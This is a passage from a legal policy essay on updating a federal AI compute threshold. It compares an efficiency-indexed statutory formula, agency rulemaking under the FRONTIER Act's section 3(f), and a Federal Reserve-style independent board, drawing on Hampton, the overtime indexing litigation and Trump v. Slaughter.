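The Supreme Court upheld a law that tied a legal number to a measured quantity in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). In the Tariff Act of 1922, Congress set import duties and stated that they should equalize production costs between the United States and the main competing country. If an investigation showed that a duty did not do this, the President had to change it by the amount needed. He could not change a duty by more than 50 percent of the statutory rate, and he had to wait for the Tariff Commission, an expert agency, to investigate and hear from the affected parties.

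In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge raised the statutory duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six, the most the law allowed. J. W. Hampton, an importer, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given the President its power to tax. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress had made the policy itself and left the President to carry it out. The Court found it sufficient that Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle", the phrase courts still use for the guidance a statute must contain.

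A threshold tied to measured efficiency would have the same parts. Congress would state an aim (keep the law applied to models above a fixed capability), name the fact to measure (how much less computation that capability now takes), and cap how far the threshold could change. The case is especially useful because production costs were hard to measure. The statute had the President consider wages, materials, selling prices and help from foreign governments, as far as he found it practicable. If the Constitution allowed an import duty based on that inquiry, it is hard to see why it would forbid a threshold based on an index with known imperfections.

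The tariff cap would be too narrow for AI, though. If a threshold of 10^26 could move only 50 percent from its original value, it could not fall below 5 × 10^25. With a halving time of eight months, it would reach that floor in eight months and stay there. Nothing in Taft's opinion limits Congress to 50 percent, so a compute statute could allow larger changes.

### What happened when an agency wrote its own formula

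The Labor Department twice tried to index its salary threshold for overtime without a formula from Congress, and lost both times. The Fair Labor Standards Act generally requires overtime pay but exempts employees who work in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". It expressly lets the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those terms "from time to time by regulations", subject to the APA. The exemption contains no salary figure, but the department has required a minimum salary since 1938, so an employee who earns less gets overtime even if the job is managerial.

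In 2016 the department issued a rule raising the minimum from $455 to $913 a week and adding automatic updates every three years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in 2017, and in a 2019 rule the department set the minimum at $684 with no automatic updates.

The 2024 rule returned to the earlier plan. It raised the minimum to $844 on July 1, 2024, and would have raised it to $1,128 on January 1, 2025. Starting in July 2027, the department would have reset it every three years using current earnings data, without a new rulemaking. The department estimated that the two increases would take the exemption away from about four million employees. Texas and a group of business associations sued.

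In *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), Judge Sean Jordan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the whole rule nationwide on November 15, 2024. He cited *Loper Bright* as requiring him to decide independently whether the department had stayed within its authority. He accepted that Congress had expressly delegated power to define the exemption, then considered the limits of that power. He addressed the salary level and the automatic updates separately.

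Jordan held that the department could use a minimum salary as a rough sign of what an employee does, but could not set it so high that it replaced the duties test Congress wrote. Of the 12.7 million salaried white-collar workers who earned less than $1,128 a week, 38 percent had duties that qualified for the exemption. For decades the department had tried to set the minimum so that it excluded no more than about 10 percent of qualifying employees in the lowest-paid regions, industries and business sizes. Jordan reasoned that a minimum that excluded so many more made salary, rather than duties, the deciding test.

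His objections to the automatic updates would apply even to a modest salary level:

- The statute calls for definitions "by regulations" under the APA, which Jordan read as requiring a new rulemaking for each change. The department could not put the number on "autopilot" and avoid public comment and judicial review.

- Congress has expressly authorized indexing in other statutes, including ones on pension funding and on oil and gas leases. It did not do so here, and a 2012 bill to index this very salary level failed.

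- The index followed salaries, while the exemption concerns duties. Employees would have lost their exempt status in 2027 although nothing about their jobs had changed.

The department's own history also weakened its case. In 2004 it had rejected indexing as "contrary to congressional intent" because Congress had not adopted it for this Act, but twenty years later it argued that it could index because Congress had not prohibited it. Jordan answered that an agency needs a grant of power, not just the absence of a prohibition. The department also pointed out that it had sometimes gone decades between updates because rulemaking was difficult. Jordan found it "puzzling" that the department would cite this difficulty as a reason to do less rulemaking.

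A second Texas court vacated the rule on December 30, 2024. The Biden administration appealed the first decision and the Trump administration appealed the second, but the department later moved to withdraw both appeals because it planned to revisit the rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, dismissed the appeals on May 5 and 7, 2026, without ruling on the merits, as the National Law Review noted. On May 15 the department removed the 2024 text from its regulations and restored the $684 minimum.

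The indexing ruling therefore comes from one trial court and binds no other, and part of it depends on the wording of the Act it interpreted. But it would be a serious problem for an agency that tried to index a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires notice and comment for each change, and a regulation under it that raised the threshold automatically every year would face Jordan's first two objections.

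His third objection would be weaker, because an efficiency index measures something relevant to the purpose of a compute threshold. A new model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026, which is a reason to treat it differently. The objection still applies to old models. If the threshold fell to 3.5 × 10^25 in 2027, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would become subject to the law without having changed.

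The Fifth Circuit had upheld the department's power to set a minimum salary two months before Jordan's decision. Robert Mayfield, who runs fast-food restaurants in Austin, argued that the department could never use salary to define the exemption because the statute refers only to duties. In *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2024) rejected this argument without deferring to the agency. She reasoned that to define a term is to explain what it means, and to delimit it is to mark its boundary. She added that a definition can combine different kinds of characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status. The full court declined to rehear the case in February 2025, according to a filing by the Pacific Legal Foundation (2025).

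Elrod also set the limit that Jordan later applied. If a proxy "frequently yields different results" from the characteristic Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statute's terms rather than defining them. This would matter if Congress regulated "models that pose a catastrophic risk" and left the definition to an agency. Training compute would then be the agency's proxy for risk, and a threshold so low that it caught mostly harmless models might exceed the agency's power. Developers could not challenge the threshold on that ground if Congress wrote it into the statute.

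Together, the two decisions suggest that an agency with express power to define a term can set a number, but probably cannot make that number update automatically. Congress can grant that power in one sentence, and Jordan's opinion treats express statutory indexing as ordinary.

### Price indexes and an efficiency index

The existing formulas work partly because people broadly accept the indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured consumer prices for more than a century, and its methods are public. Other agencies apply the result, so the Social Security Administration cannot adjust the index to get the benefit increase it wants. No official efficiency index has a comparable history, and Congress would probably have to create one.

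Even tying updates to prices requires choosing an index. The chained CPI, which better accounts for how shoppers switch between products, grows about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly than the CPI-W. Using it for Social Security from 2027 would close 16 percent of the program's 75-year funding gap, according to the American Action Forum's *SSA Announces 2.8 Percent Social Security COLA for 2026*. Yet after two years, a benefit would be only about half a percent lower.

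Published estimates of the annual fall in the computation needed for AI range from threefold to sixtyfold. A threshold of 10^26 would fall in one year to 3.3 × 10^25 under the lowest estimate and 1.7 × 10^24 under the highest, a difference of a factor of 20. After two years they would differ by a factor of 400, so whoever chose the method would in effect choose the threshold.

Some of that spread comes from measuring different things, and a statute could narrow it by naming the capability to be measured. Efficiency gains would still be harder to observe than shop prices, because leading developers keep many of their training methods secret, and those who want a higher threshold would have a reason to hide their gains. The index would also need a new test once every new model gets nearly full marks on the old one, because the old test could no longer show how little computation a given score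 requires.

A critic can fairly say that the formula only moves discretion from the agency that publishes the threshold to the office that produces the index. This could matter constitutionally because, as Elrod notes, several Supreme Court justices have been willing to reconsider the present test for delegations. Under the stricter test that three of them supported in 2019, Congress could leave fact-finding to the executive branch but would have to make every policy judgment itself. Multiplying by a published index would easily pass that test. Choosing which dangerous capability the index follows looks much more like a policy judgment, so Congress would do better to make that choice in the statute.

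Supporters reasonably answer that the index office could settle the remaining technical choices through notice and comment, before anyone knows which companies the next threshold will cover, and then apply the same method for several years. Developers could contest the method once instead of every year. I don't think this makes an efficiency index as dependable as the CPI, but it would be harder to manipulate than a number that officials choose afresh each time.

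### Clauses the statute would need

The missing October price index showed that a formula alone would not be enough. The draft below assigns the index to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and the calculation to the Secretary of Energy, so that different officials handle each. The figures are illustrative.

> (a) *Calculation.* The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, multiplied by the latest efficiency index and divided by the index for 2027. The Secretary shall publish the threshold by May 1 each year, notwithstanding section 553 of title 5. It takes effect on July 1.
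>
> (b) *Models covered.* The threshold in force on the day a developer begins training a model applies to that model.
>
> (c) *Revisions.* The Secretary shall use the index as it stands on April 1. A later revision affects only later thresholds.
>
> (d) *Errors.* If the Secretary or NIST makes a calculation error, the Secretary shall publish a corrected threshold within 30 days. The correction applies only to training that begins afterward.
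>
> (e) *Changes of method.* NIST may change its method only after notice and comment. It shall publish the index under both methods for one year and link the new series to the old.
>
> (f) *Missing or discontinued index.* If NIST publishes no index by April 1, the Secretary shall assume the same percentage change as in the previous year. If NIST publishes none for a second year in a row, the threshold stays the same until Congress provides a replacement.
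>
> (g) *Limits.* Each annual threshold must be at least one quarter of the previous one and no more than twice the previous one. The threshold may not fall below 10^24 operations or rise above 10^26.

Clause (b) deals with Jordan's complaint about people whose legal status changes when nothing else has. It also lets a developer know before training which threshold applies.

Revisions and errors need separate clauses because a revision reflects better data, while an error is an avoidable mistake. In 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics discovered an error in the CPI that had made the previous Social Security increase 2.4 percent instead of 2.5, and Congress had to pass a law to compensate beneficiaries. Clause (d) would let the Secretary correct an error without waiting for Congress and would protect a developer who had relied on the published number.

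Clause (f) borrows from the Treasury's rules for inflation-protected bonds, which project a missing price index from its most recent twelve-month change. Clause (f) limits the projection to one year because AI progress is much less regular than inflation.

The annual limit in clause (g) allows for a halving time as short as six months. With a halving time of eight months, the threshold would fall to 3.5 × 10^25 in the first year and the limit would not apply. If the index showed a sixtyfold gain, the threshold would stop at 2.5 × 10^25, and the rest of the fall would carry over to later years because each calculation starts again from 10^26. A tighter limit would risk applying every year, in which case the limit would determine the threshold instead of the index.

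The lower bound of 10^24 would take effect at the fourth annual update at the earliest, or at the fifth if the halving time stays at eight months. By then a threshold based on training compute might cover hundreds of ordinary models, or miss dangerous ones that rely on computation after training. Congress would have to decide whether to lower the bound or regulate something other than training compute.

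## The case for agency rulemaking under an express delegation

A statutory formula works only while the index measures what Congress cares about, and it would stop working if developers moved most of their computation out of training. An agency with authority to set the threshold could notice this change and depart from the index without waiting for Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that agencies can update definitions far more easily than Congress can amend laws, and can build deeper expertise in a narrow field.

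Under this approach, an official uses the index as evidence when setting a threshold and is responsible for the decision. The official must publish the evidence, reply to critics and give reasons, so developers can contest a threshold before it binds them, and a court can later see how the agency reached it.

The power has to come from express words in the statute, as an older dispute over electric motors shows. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that treated motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. A federal court found Congress's definition of the term ambiguous and upheld the rule in 2011 under Chevron. The statute lets the department set efficiency standards for these motors but does not expressly let it define them, so the same rule would be harder to defend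 today, according to the Institute's paper.

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill whose final version Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have created the same problem for compute. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, which is an efficiency index expressed in words. If a federal statute used that language without telling an agency to turn it into a number each year, developers could challenge every number the agency announced. Congress can prevent this with one sentence of express delegation. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one.

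### One update under section 553

Suppose Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the index shows a halving time of eight months over the past year. One update would go as follows:

1. The department publishes a proposed threshold of 3.5 × 10^25 in the Federal Register and cites its legal authority. Section 553 itself asks for little more, but courts have long expected agencies to disclose the technical data they rely on. The department would therefore publish the index, the test results behind it and the calculation.

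2. Anyone may send in written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum period, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. A developer might report that its own training runs show a halving time of 12 months, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. A safety group might answer with a dangerous model that needed only 2 × 10^25.

3. The department considers the comments and answers the significant ones. It may change the number if commenters could have seen the change coming. A move to 5 × 10^25 would probably pass that test. Replacing compute with a count of users would probably require a new proposal.

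4. The department issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. If the rule is economically significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it first, which typically adds several months.

5. The rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or about 60 days if it is a major rule.

Confidential data complicates the second step. A developer whose private records contradict the index will want the department to use those records without publishing them. The department can protect trade secrets, but its number becomes easier to challenge the more it depends on data that other commenters never saw. NIST could reduce the problem by publishing pooled results from several developers.

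The department could not normally skip public comment. Comment is "unnecessary" when an agency applies a fixed formula, but here the department is making a choice. An agency can also claim good cause when the procedure would be impracticable. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe how the government relied on this ground for decades to issue weekly limits on crop sales, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. That reasoning would hardly apply to a threshold reset once a year.

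### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to this model of any bill in Congress. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and two cosponsors from each party. It was still in committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Like S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then.

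The first of four paragraphs in section 3(f), in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, provides that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds that sort developers into tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish reports on new models and report serious safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a government-licensed verifier.

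All the tiers start from the compute threshold, so raising it could release a developer from the whole Act. The Commerce Secretary would then also lose the emergency power to suspend any of that developer's models that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The second paragraph requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The bill defines that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Under Secretary must consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on some of the regulated companies. The word "determines" helps the agency in court because it shows that Congress gave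 the choice to an official. Whether the criteria are definite enough to satisfy the Constitution is a separate question.

Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach 10^26 operations, which can be a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the first paragraph forbids lowering it. An efficiency index could therefore be used only to argue against an increase. If the Under Secretary proposed 3 × 10^26 because dozens of companies had crossed the old threshold, a commenter could use the index to show that models below the new one were as capable as those that had worried Congress.

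With a halving time of eight months, a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 would match one that took 4 × 10^26 in 2026. The older model would be well above the threshold and the newer one below it. The Under Secretary could publish this finding but not act on it.

The third paragraph requires the Under Secretary to review the number at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision and its basis online. A decision to leave the number unchanged would not need notice and comment. Developers would not have to wait for the review, because section 553 lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

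Under the fourth paragraph, a new threshold takes effect no earlier than 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on. A developer that failed to report an incident before an increase would remain liable for it. The long delay is odd because the power can only relieve developers of duties, and the APA exempts rules that relieve a restriction even from its usual 30-day wait. Six months of warning would be much more useful to a developer about to come under the Act for the first time.

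Section 3(f) also contains a drafting error. It refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the bill numbers them as paragraphs (1) to (22). Because "l" is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, a court would probably read the reference as Congress intended, but the sponsors should fix it before a developer bases an argument on it.

### Why the sponsors might want only increases

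The sponsors have not explained this choice in detail, but their statements suggest a reason. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and sparing startups. A fixed threshold would lose that focus as more models crossed it, while an official who can raise the threshold could keep the group small.

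Some supporters of congressional approval might also accept an increase-only power, because an official could release companies from the Act but only Congress could bring new ones in. This answers the objection that unelected officials would impose heavy duties on companies that had none before. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office accordingly calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

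The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because the bill's criterion is catastrophic risk, which won't always be confined to models trained above a fixed amount of compute. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but argues that the Under Secretary should be able to move the threshold in either direction, because it is unsafe to assume that progress will always come from bigger training runs. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* asks the sponsors to let the official lower the threshold instead of raising it. King's version is better because an official who could only lower the threshold couldn't correct it when it covered too many harmless models.

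The gap is more serious because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. If courts read that ban to include models below the federal threshold, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could extend such duties to an efficient but dangerous model.

Changing "increase" to "adjust" in the first paragraph, with a matching change in the third, would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it. The fourth paragraph would then need revision too, because a lower threshold could require a developer to file incident reports on a model it had trained years earlier, unless Congress added a rule like clause (b) of the draft formula.

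### Broader and narrower delegations

In June 2026, the sponsors released an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that provided only for recommendations. From January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would have recommended each year whether to update key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's procedure is similar. The draft's transparency and audit duties would have lapsed three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes, so Congress might have received only one or two recommendations while the duties were in force. The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks after the draft, included a power to change the threshold itself.

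The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went much further in its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, according to a summary in thezvi's *RTFB*. Under section 553, its administrator could "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in the definitions, including those for developers, chips and computing clusters. The stated purpose was to ensure the definitions kept protecting against major security risks despite changes "such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

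An administrator with the model bill's power to move the threshold up or down could lower it in line with an efficiency index, and a developer would find it very hard to argue that Congress had not meant to allow this. But the bill's clause contained no limits on the size of a change, no review schedule and no instruction to spare low-risk developers. The FRONTIER Act is more careful about reviews and low-risk developers. A good statute could combine the model bill's power with the FRONTIER Act's criteria and regular reviews.

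The Institute for Law and AI's paper recommends considering two definitions together. Congress would write a general definition of the models that concern it, and an agency would write a detailed one that the agency could update. Executive Order 14110 worked this way. It described models that pose serious risks to security, told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations until the department acted. Similarly, the final version of SB 1047 would have had a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, with 10^26 operations remaining in force until it did.

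A federal statute might cover models with a stated dangerous capability, set an initial compute threshold of 10^26, and authorize the Secretary to replace that number by regulation. The agency would know the threshold's purpose from the general definition, and the initial number would make the law workable from the first day. Congress would need to specify how the definition and the threshold relate. Otherwise, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold could argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability and so falls outside the law.

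Congress also has to decide whether the agency may change only the number or the measure as well. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best". An agency that can change only a compute number could also be left with an obsolete measure. King would therefore let the Commerce Department designate benchmarks as a second way for a model to qualify. A broader power is more useful if the technology changes, but it gives challengers more grounds to argue that Congress delegated too much.

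### Slow rules, industry influence and reversal

Rulemaking may be too slow for a threshold that should change every year. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates ranging from six months to more than four years per rule, with averages of about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. An agency might calculate a new threshold at the start of an 18-month rulemaking and then wait another six months for it to take effect. If the appropriate threshold halved every eight months, the new one would be eight times too high on its first day.

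The agency can avoid much of this by proposing the threshold it expects to need on the effective date. It could also put several years of thresholds in one rule. Starting from 10^26 with a halving time of eight months, the thresholds would be 3.5 × 10^25 after one year, 1.25 × 10^25 after two and 4.4 × 10^24 after three. The public could comment on each number, which it could not do with the overtime rule's automatic updates because they depended on future data. Jordan did strike down an increase the Labor Department had scheduled in advance, but he did so because the salary was too high. If the index later showed slower progress, the agency could amend the remaining numbers.

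Congress can also speed up rulemaking by setting a deadline, shortening the comment period, exempting the rule from White House review, or letting a new threshold take effect before the agency takes comments. Shorter procedures give developers less time to find mistakes, so they make the most sense for small changes that follow an established method.

A second objection is that regulated companies would have too much influence. They hold the best data on training efficiency, employ most of the people who understand it, and can afford to answer every proposal in detail. But they would also lobby Congress, often in private. In a rulemaking, the agency has to answer their significant arguments in public, and outside researchers can reply with their own evidence. These checks work only if the agency has enough experts to verify what companies tell it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing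 office* points out that the bill authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office and no special hiring power. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts.

The agency might also not want to regulate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but still thinks a federal framework could be worth enacting because it would be available if the administration changed its mind. For a threshold, though, delay does more harm every month, and an official who "may" update it can choose not to. A required review helps by making the official explain inaction in public.

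Finally, a new administration can undo the last one's rules through the same rulemaking procedure. The overtime salary minimum has changed direction under each new administration since 2016, partly because of court rulings. Developers plan training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changed with every election would make that planning harder. Supporters of rulemaking can reply that a reversal takes time and the agency must give reasons for it. An official who wanted a much higher threshold would have to address the published index and the earlier findings.

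The FRONTIER Act protects the threshold less against increases than against decreases. It sets no maximum, so an Under Secretary who opposed the law could propose 10^28 operations and try to justify it under the criteria. A successor who wanted to return to 10^26 could argue that doing so merely repeals an earlier rule, which the APA treats as ordinary rulemaking, but developers would answer that Congress authorized only increases. The bill does not settle this question. If it let the Under Secretary adjust the number in both directions, the successor could clearly undo the increase, and so could every later administration.

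## The case for an independent body on the model of the Federal Reserve

A President who can fire the official in charge of a compute threshold has a good deal of control over the threshold. Supporters of an independent body would instead have a board of experts set it, with long terms and secure funding. A statute would also give the members for-cause protection, which bars the President from removing them without a stated reason such as neglect of duty.

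The usual comparison is with interest rates. Low rates help the economy quickly and the inflation comes later, so a politician facing an election has a reason to want rates too low. A brief from former Treasury secretaries makes this argument for leaving rates to officials whom politicians cannot easily fire, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on it in her concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

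Lowering a compute threshold creates a similar temptation. It immediately burdens a few companies, which can complain to the White House right away, while the benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. If the threshold should halve every eight months, an official who delays an update by eight months to get past an election leaves it twice as high as it should be. An official could also update the threshold on schedule but assume a halving time of 12 months instead of eight. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would then be 2.5 × 10^25 instead of 1.25 × 10^25. That would exempt a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and few outsiders could tell whether the official had chosen the longer halving time honestly.

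A compute threshold is harder to evaluate than an interest rate. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue goals such as stable prices and high employment, and the public can see fairly soon whether it is meeting them. No monthly figure shows whether a compute threshold is too high, so an independent board could be wrong for years before anyone noticed. Experts also have no special claim to decide whether the law should target dangerous capabilities or the largest developers. The case for independence is therefore much stronger for measuring efficiency than for choosing which models to regulate.

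### What Congress could copy

| Feature | At the Federal Reserve | On a threshold board |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms | Congress could copy the terms, but they would not stop a President from firing members early |
| Removal | The President may remove a governor only for cause | Courts would almost certainly strike this down if the board set the threshold |
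| Money | The Board of Governors sets its own budget | Congress could let the board charge developers fees |
| Private participation | Commercial banks own the 12 regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates | Developers with a vote would be regulating their competitors |

Secure funding is the easiest of these features to copy. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. A threshold board funded the same way would not have to fear Congress cutting its budget over an unpopular threshold. But its members would still need protection from the President, which the Court ruled out for most agencies in June 2026.

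### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) allowed Congress to protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these.

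Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had held that a President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. But in Humphrey's case the Court decided that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and involved no executive power. Humphrey had died, so his estate collected the back pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress then created many more such commissions, and courts at first read the decision broadly enough to protect them.

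In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Article II of the Constitution gives the President all executive power, and that he must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise it for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, leaving only the observation that this rule need not apply to a body with no executive power.

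On this reasoning, a board that set a compute threshold by regulation would exercise executive power. Roberts put rulemaking first in his list of the FTC's executive functions. He described the FTC's power to define phrases such as "unfair or deceptive" practices as "executive through and through". Defining which models count as frontier models is the same kind of work.

Having one narrow task probably wouldn't help the board's defenders distinguish it from the FTC, which enforces about 80 statutes, adjudicates cases itself and sues companies for billions of dollars. Roberts wrote that the Court had long ago abandoned the idea that some powers are only partly executive, and he rejected Slaughter's proposal that courts ask whether Congress had acted reasonably in protecting a particular agency.

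The majority also disputed the practical argument for independence, reasoning that an agency the President cannot control becomes more responsive to Congress, which is no less political. Justice Gorsuch added in a concurrence that Humphrey had been a failed Senate candidate with close ties to a lumber industry the FTC had investigated. Members of a threshold board could have similar industry ties, since many people who understand large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out.

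Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, defended the older view. She argued that Congress and Presidents had together decided to insulate matters such as nuclear energy and workplace safety from partisan politics because they call for expertise as well as electoral support. Her argument could easily extend to AI thresholds, but it would need two more votes for a majority on the Court.

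Writing for-cause protection into an AI statute anyway, in the hope that a different Court would uphold it, could backfire. When the Court has found such protection unconstitutional, it has usually removed the protection and left the agency's powers in place, so the President would end up controlling a board that Congress had designed to be independent of him. Justice Gorsuch warned that Congress would then struggle to take the power back, because the President could veto the attempt.

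A fallback clause would reduce that risk. Congress put one in a 1985 budget law that gave the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, a decisive role in spending cuts. When the Supreme Court struck down that role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the fallback took effect, and cuts required a joint resolution of Congress. A compute statute could similarly switch the threshold to a statutory formula if a court removes the board's protection.

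### What Trump v. Cook decided

On the same day it ruled against Slaughter, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025 Trump had announced that he was firing her for cause, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the board. No earlier President had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

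*Cook* is an interim ruling. A federal district court had issued a preliminary injunction that kept Cook in office during the case, and the court of appeals declined to suspend it. The government then asked the Supreme Court for a stay, which would have suspended the injunction during the appeal. The Court denied it five to four because the government had not shown that it was likely to win. Roberts again wrote the opinion, this time joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson.

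The Court rested the denial on a narrow ground. The Federal Reserve Act gives governors a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, and the majority read this to require notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump's social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet that standard. The Court made no finding about the mortgages and did not fully define "cause", although it said the word sets a substantial threshold. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* emphasized that Trump may try again with proper notice.

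The government did not dispute that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors from removal without cause, but Justice Thomas did in his dissent. The majority responded by concluding that the protection is constitutional. Justices Alito and Barrett, in separate dissents, objected to reaching that conclusion so early in the case. Justice Kavanaugh replied that leaving the question open could unsettle the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the constitutional conclusion as part of the holding. Lower courts will probably do the same, even though the ruling came on a request for interim relief.

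The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Both banks were run by directors who answered mostly to private stockholders, and the President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had argued that people would not trust a national bank if they suspected the government of using it to meet temporary needs. Roberts concluded that the founding generation deliberately kept monetary policy away from the President, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

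### Whether a threshold board could use the exception

Hamilton's reasoning applies fairly well to compute thresholds. Developers and the public would trust a threshold more if nobody suspected the White House of adjusting it to help a friend. But the majority relied on a tradition going back to 1791, and AI thresholds have none. If independence only had to be useful, many of the agencies in Sotomayor's dissent would have qualified too.

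The closest early counterpart to an efficiency index counts against the case for an independent body. In 1792 Congress created a board to check that coins from the new national mint contained the right amount of precious metal, a technical measurement against a legal standard. Slaughter cited it as an early example of independence, but the Supreme Court answered that Cabinet secretaries held most of the board's seats and that the President could remove any member.

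Congress could not solve the problem by giving the Federal Reserve itself authority over the threshold. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Supreme Court warned that it was not approving additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding which AI developers must publish safety reports is far removed from monetary policy.

Even a board that somehow kept its protection might not be able to act alone. Kavanaugh had raised this possibility a year earlier in a concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone subsidies. He wrote that voters can hold the President responsible for an executive agency's decision, but have nobody to blame for an independent agency's. He suggested that the Court could either overrule or narrow *Humphrey's Executor*, as it then did in *Slaughter*, or apply a stricter nondelegation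 doctrine to independent agencies, perhaps requiring Congress to approve their rules first. That requirement would subject a protected threshold board to the approval procedure in S. 2938 and its delays.

Kavanaugh also noted that courts don't usually infer for-cause protection when a statute is silent. A fixed term alone would not provide it either. The Supreme Court explained in *Cook* that when the President can fire an official at will, the term only sets the maximum time the official may serve.

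### A body that measures and advises

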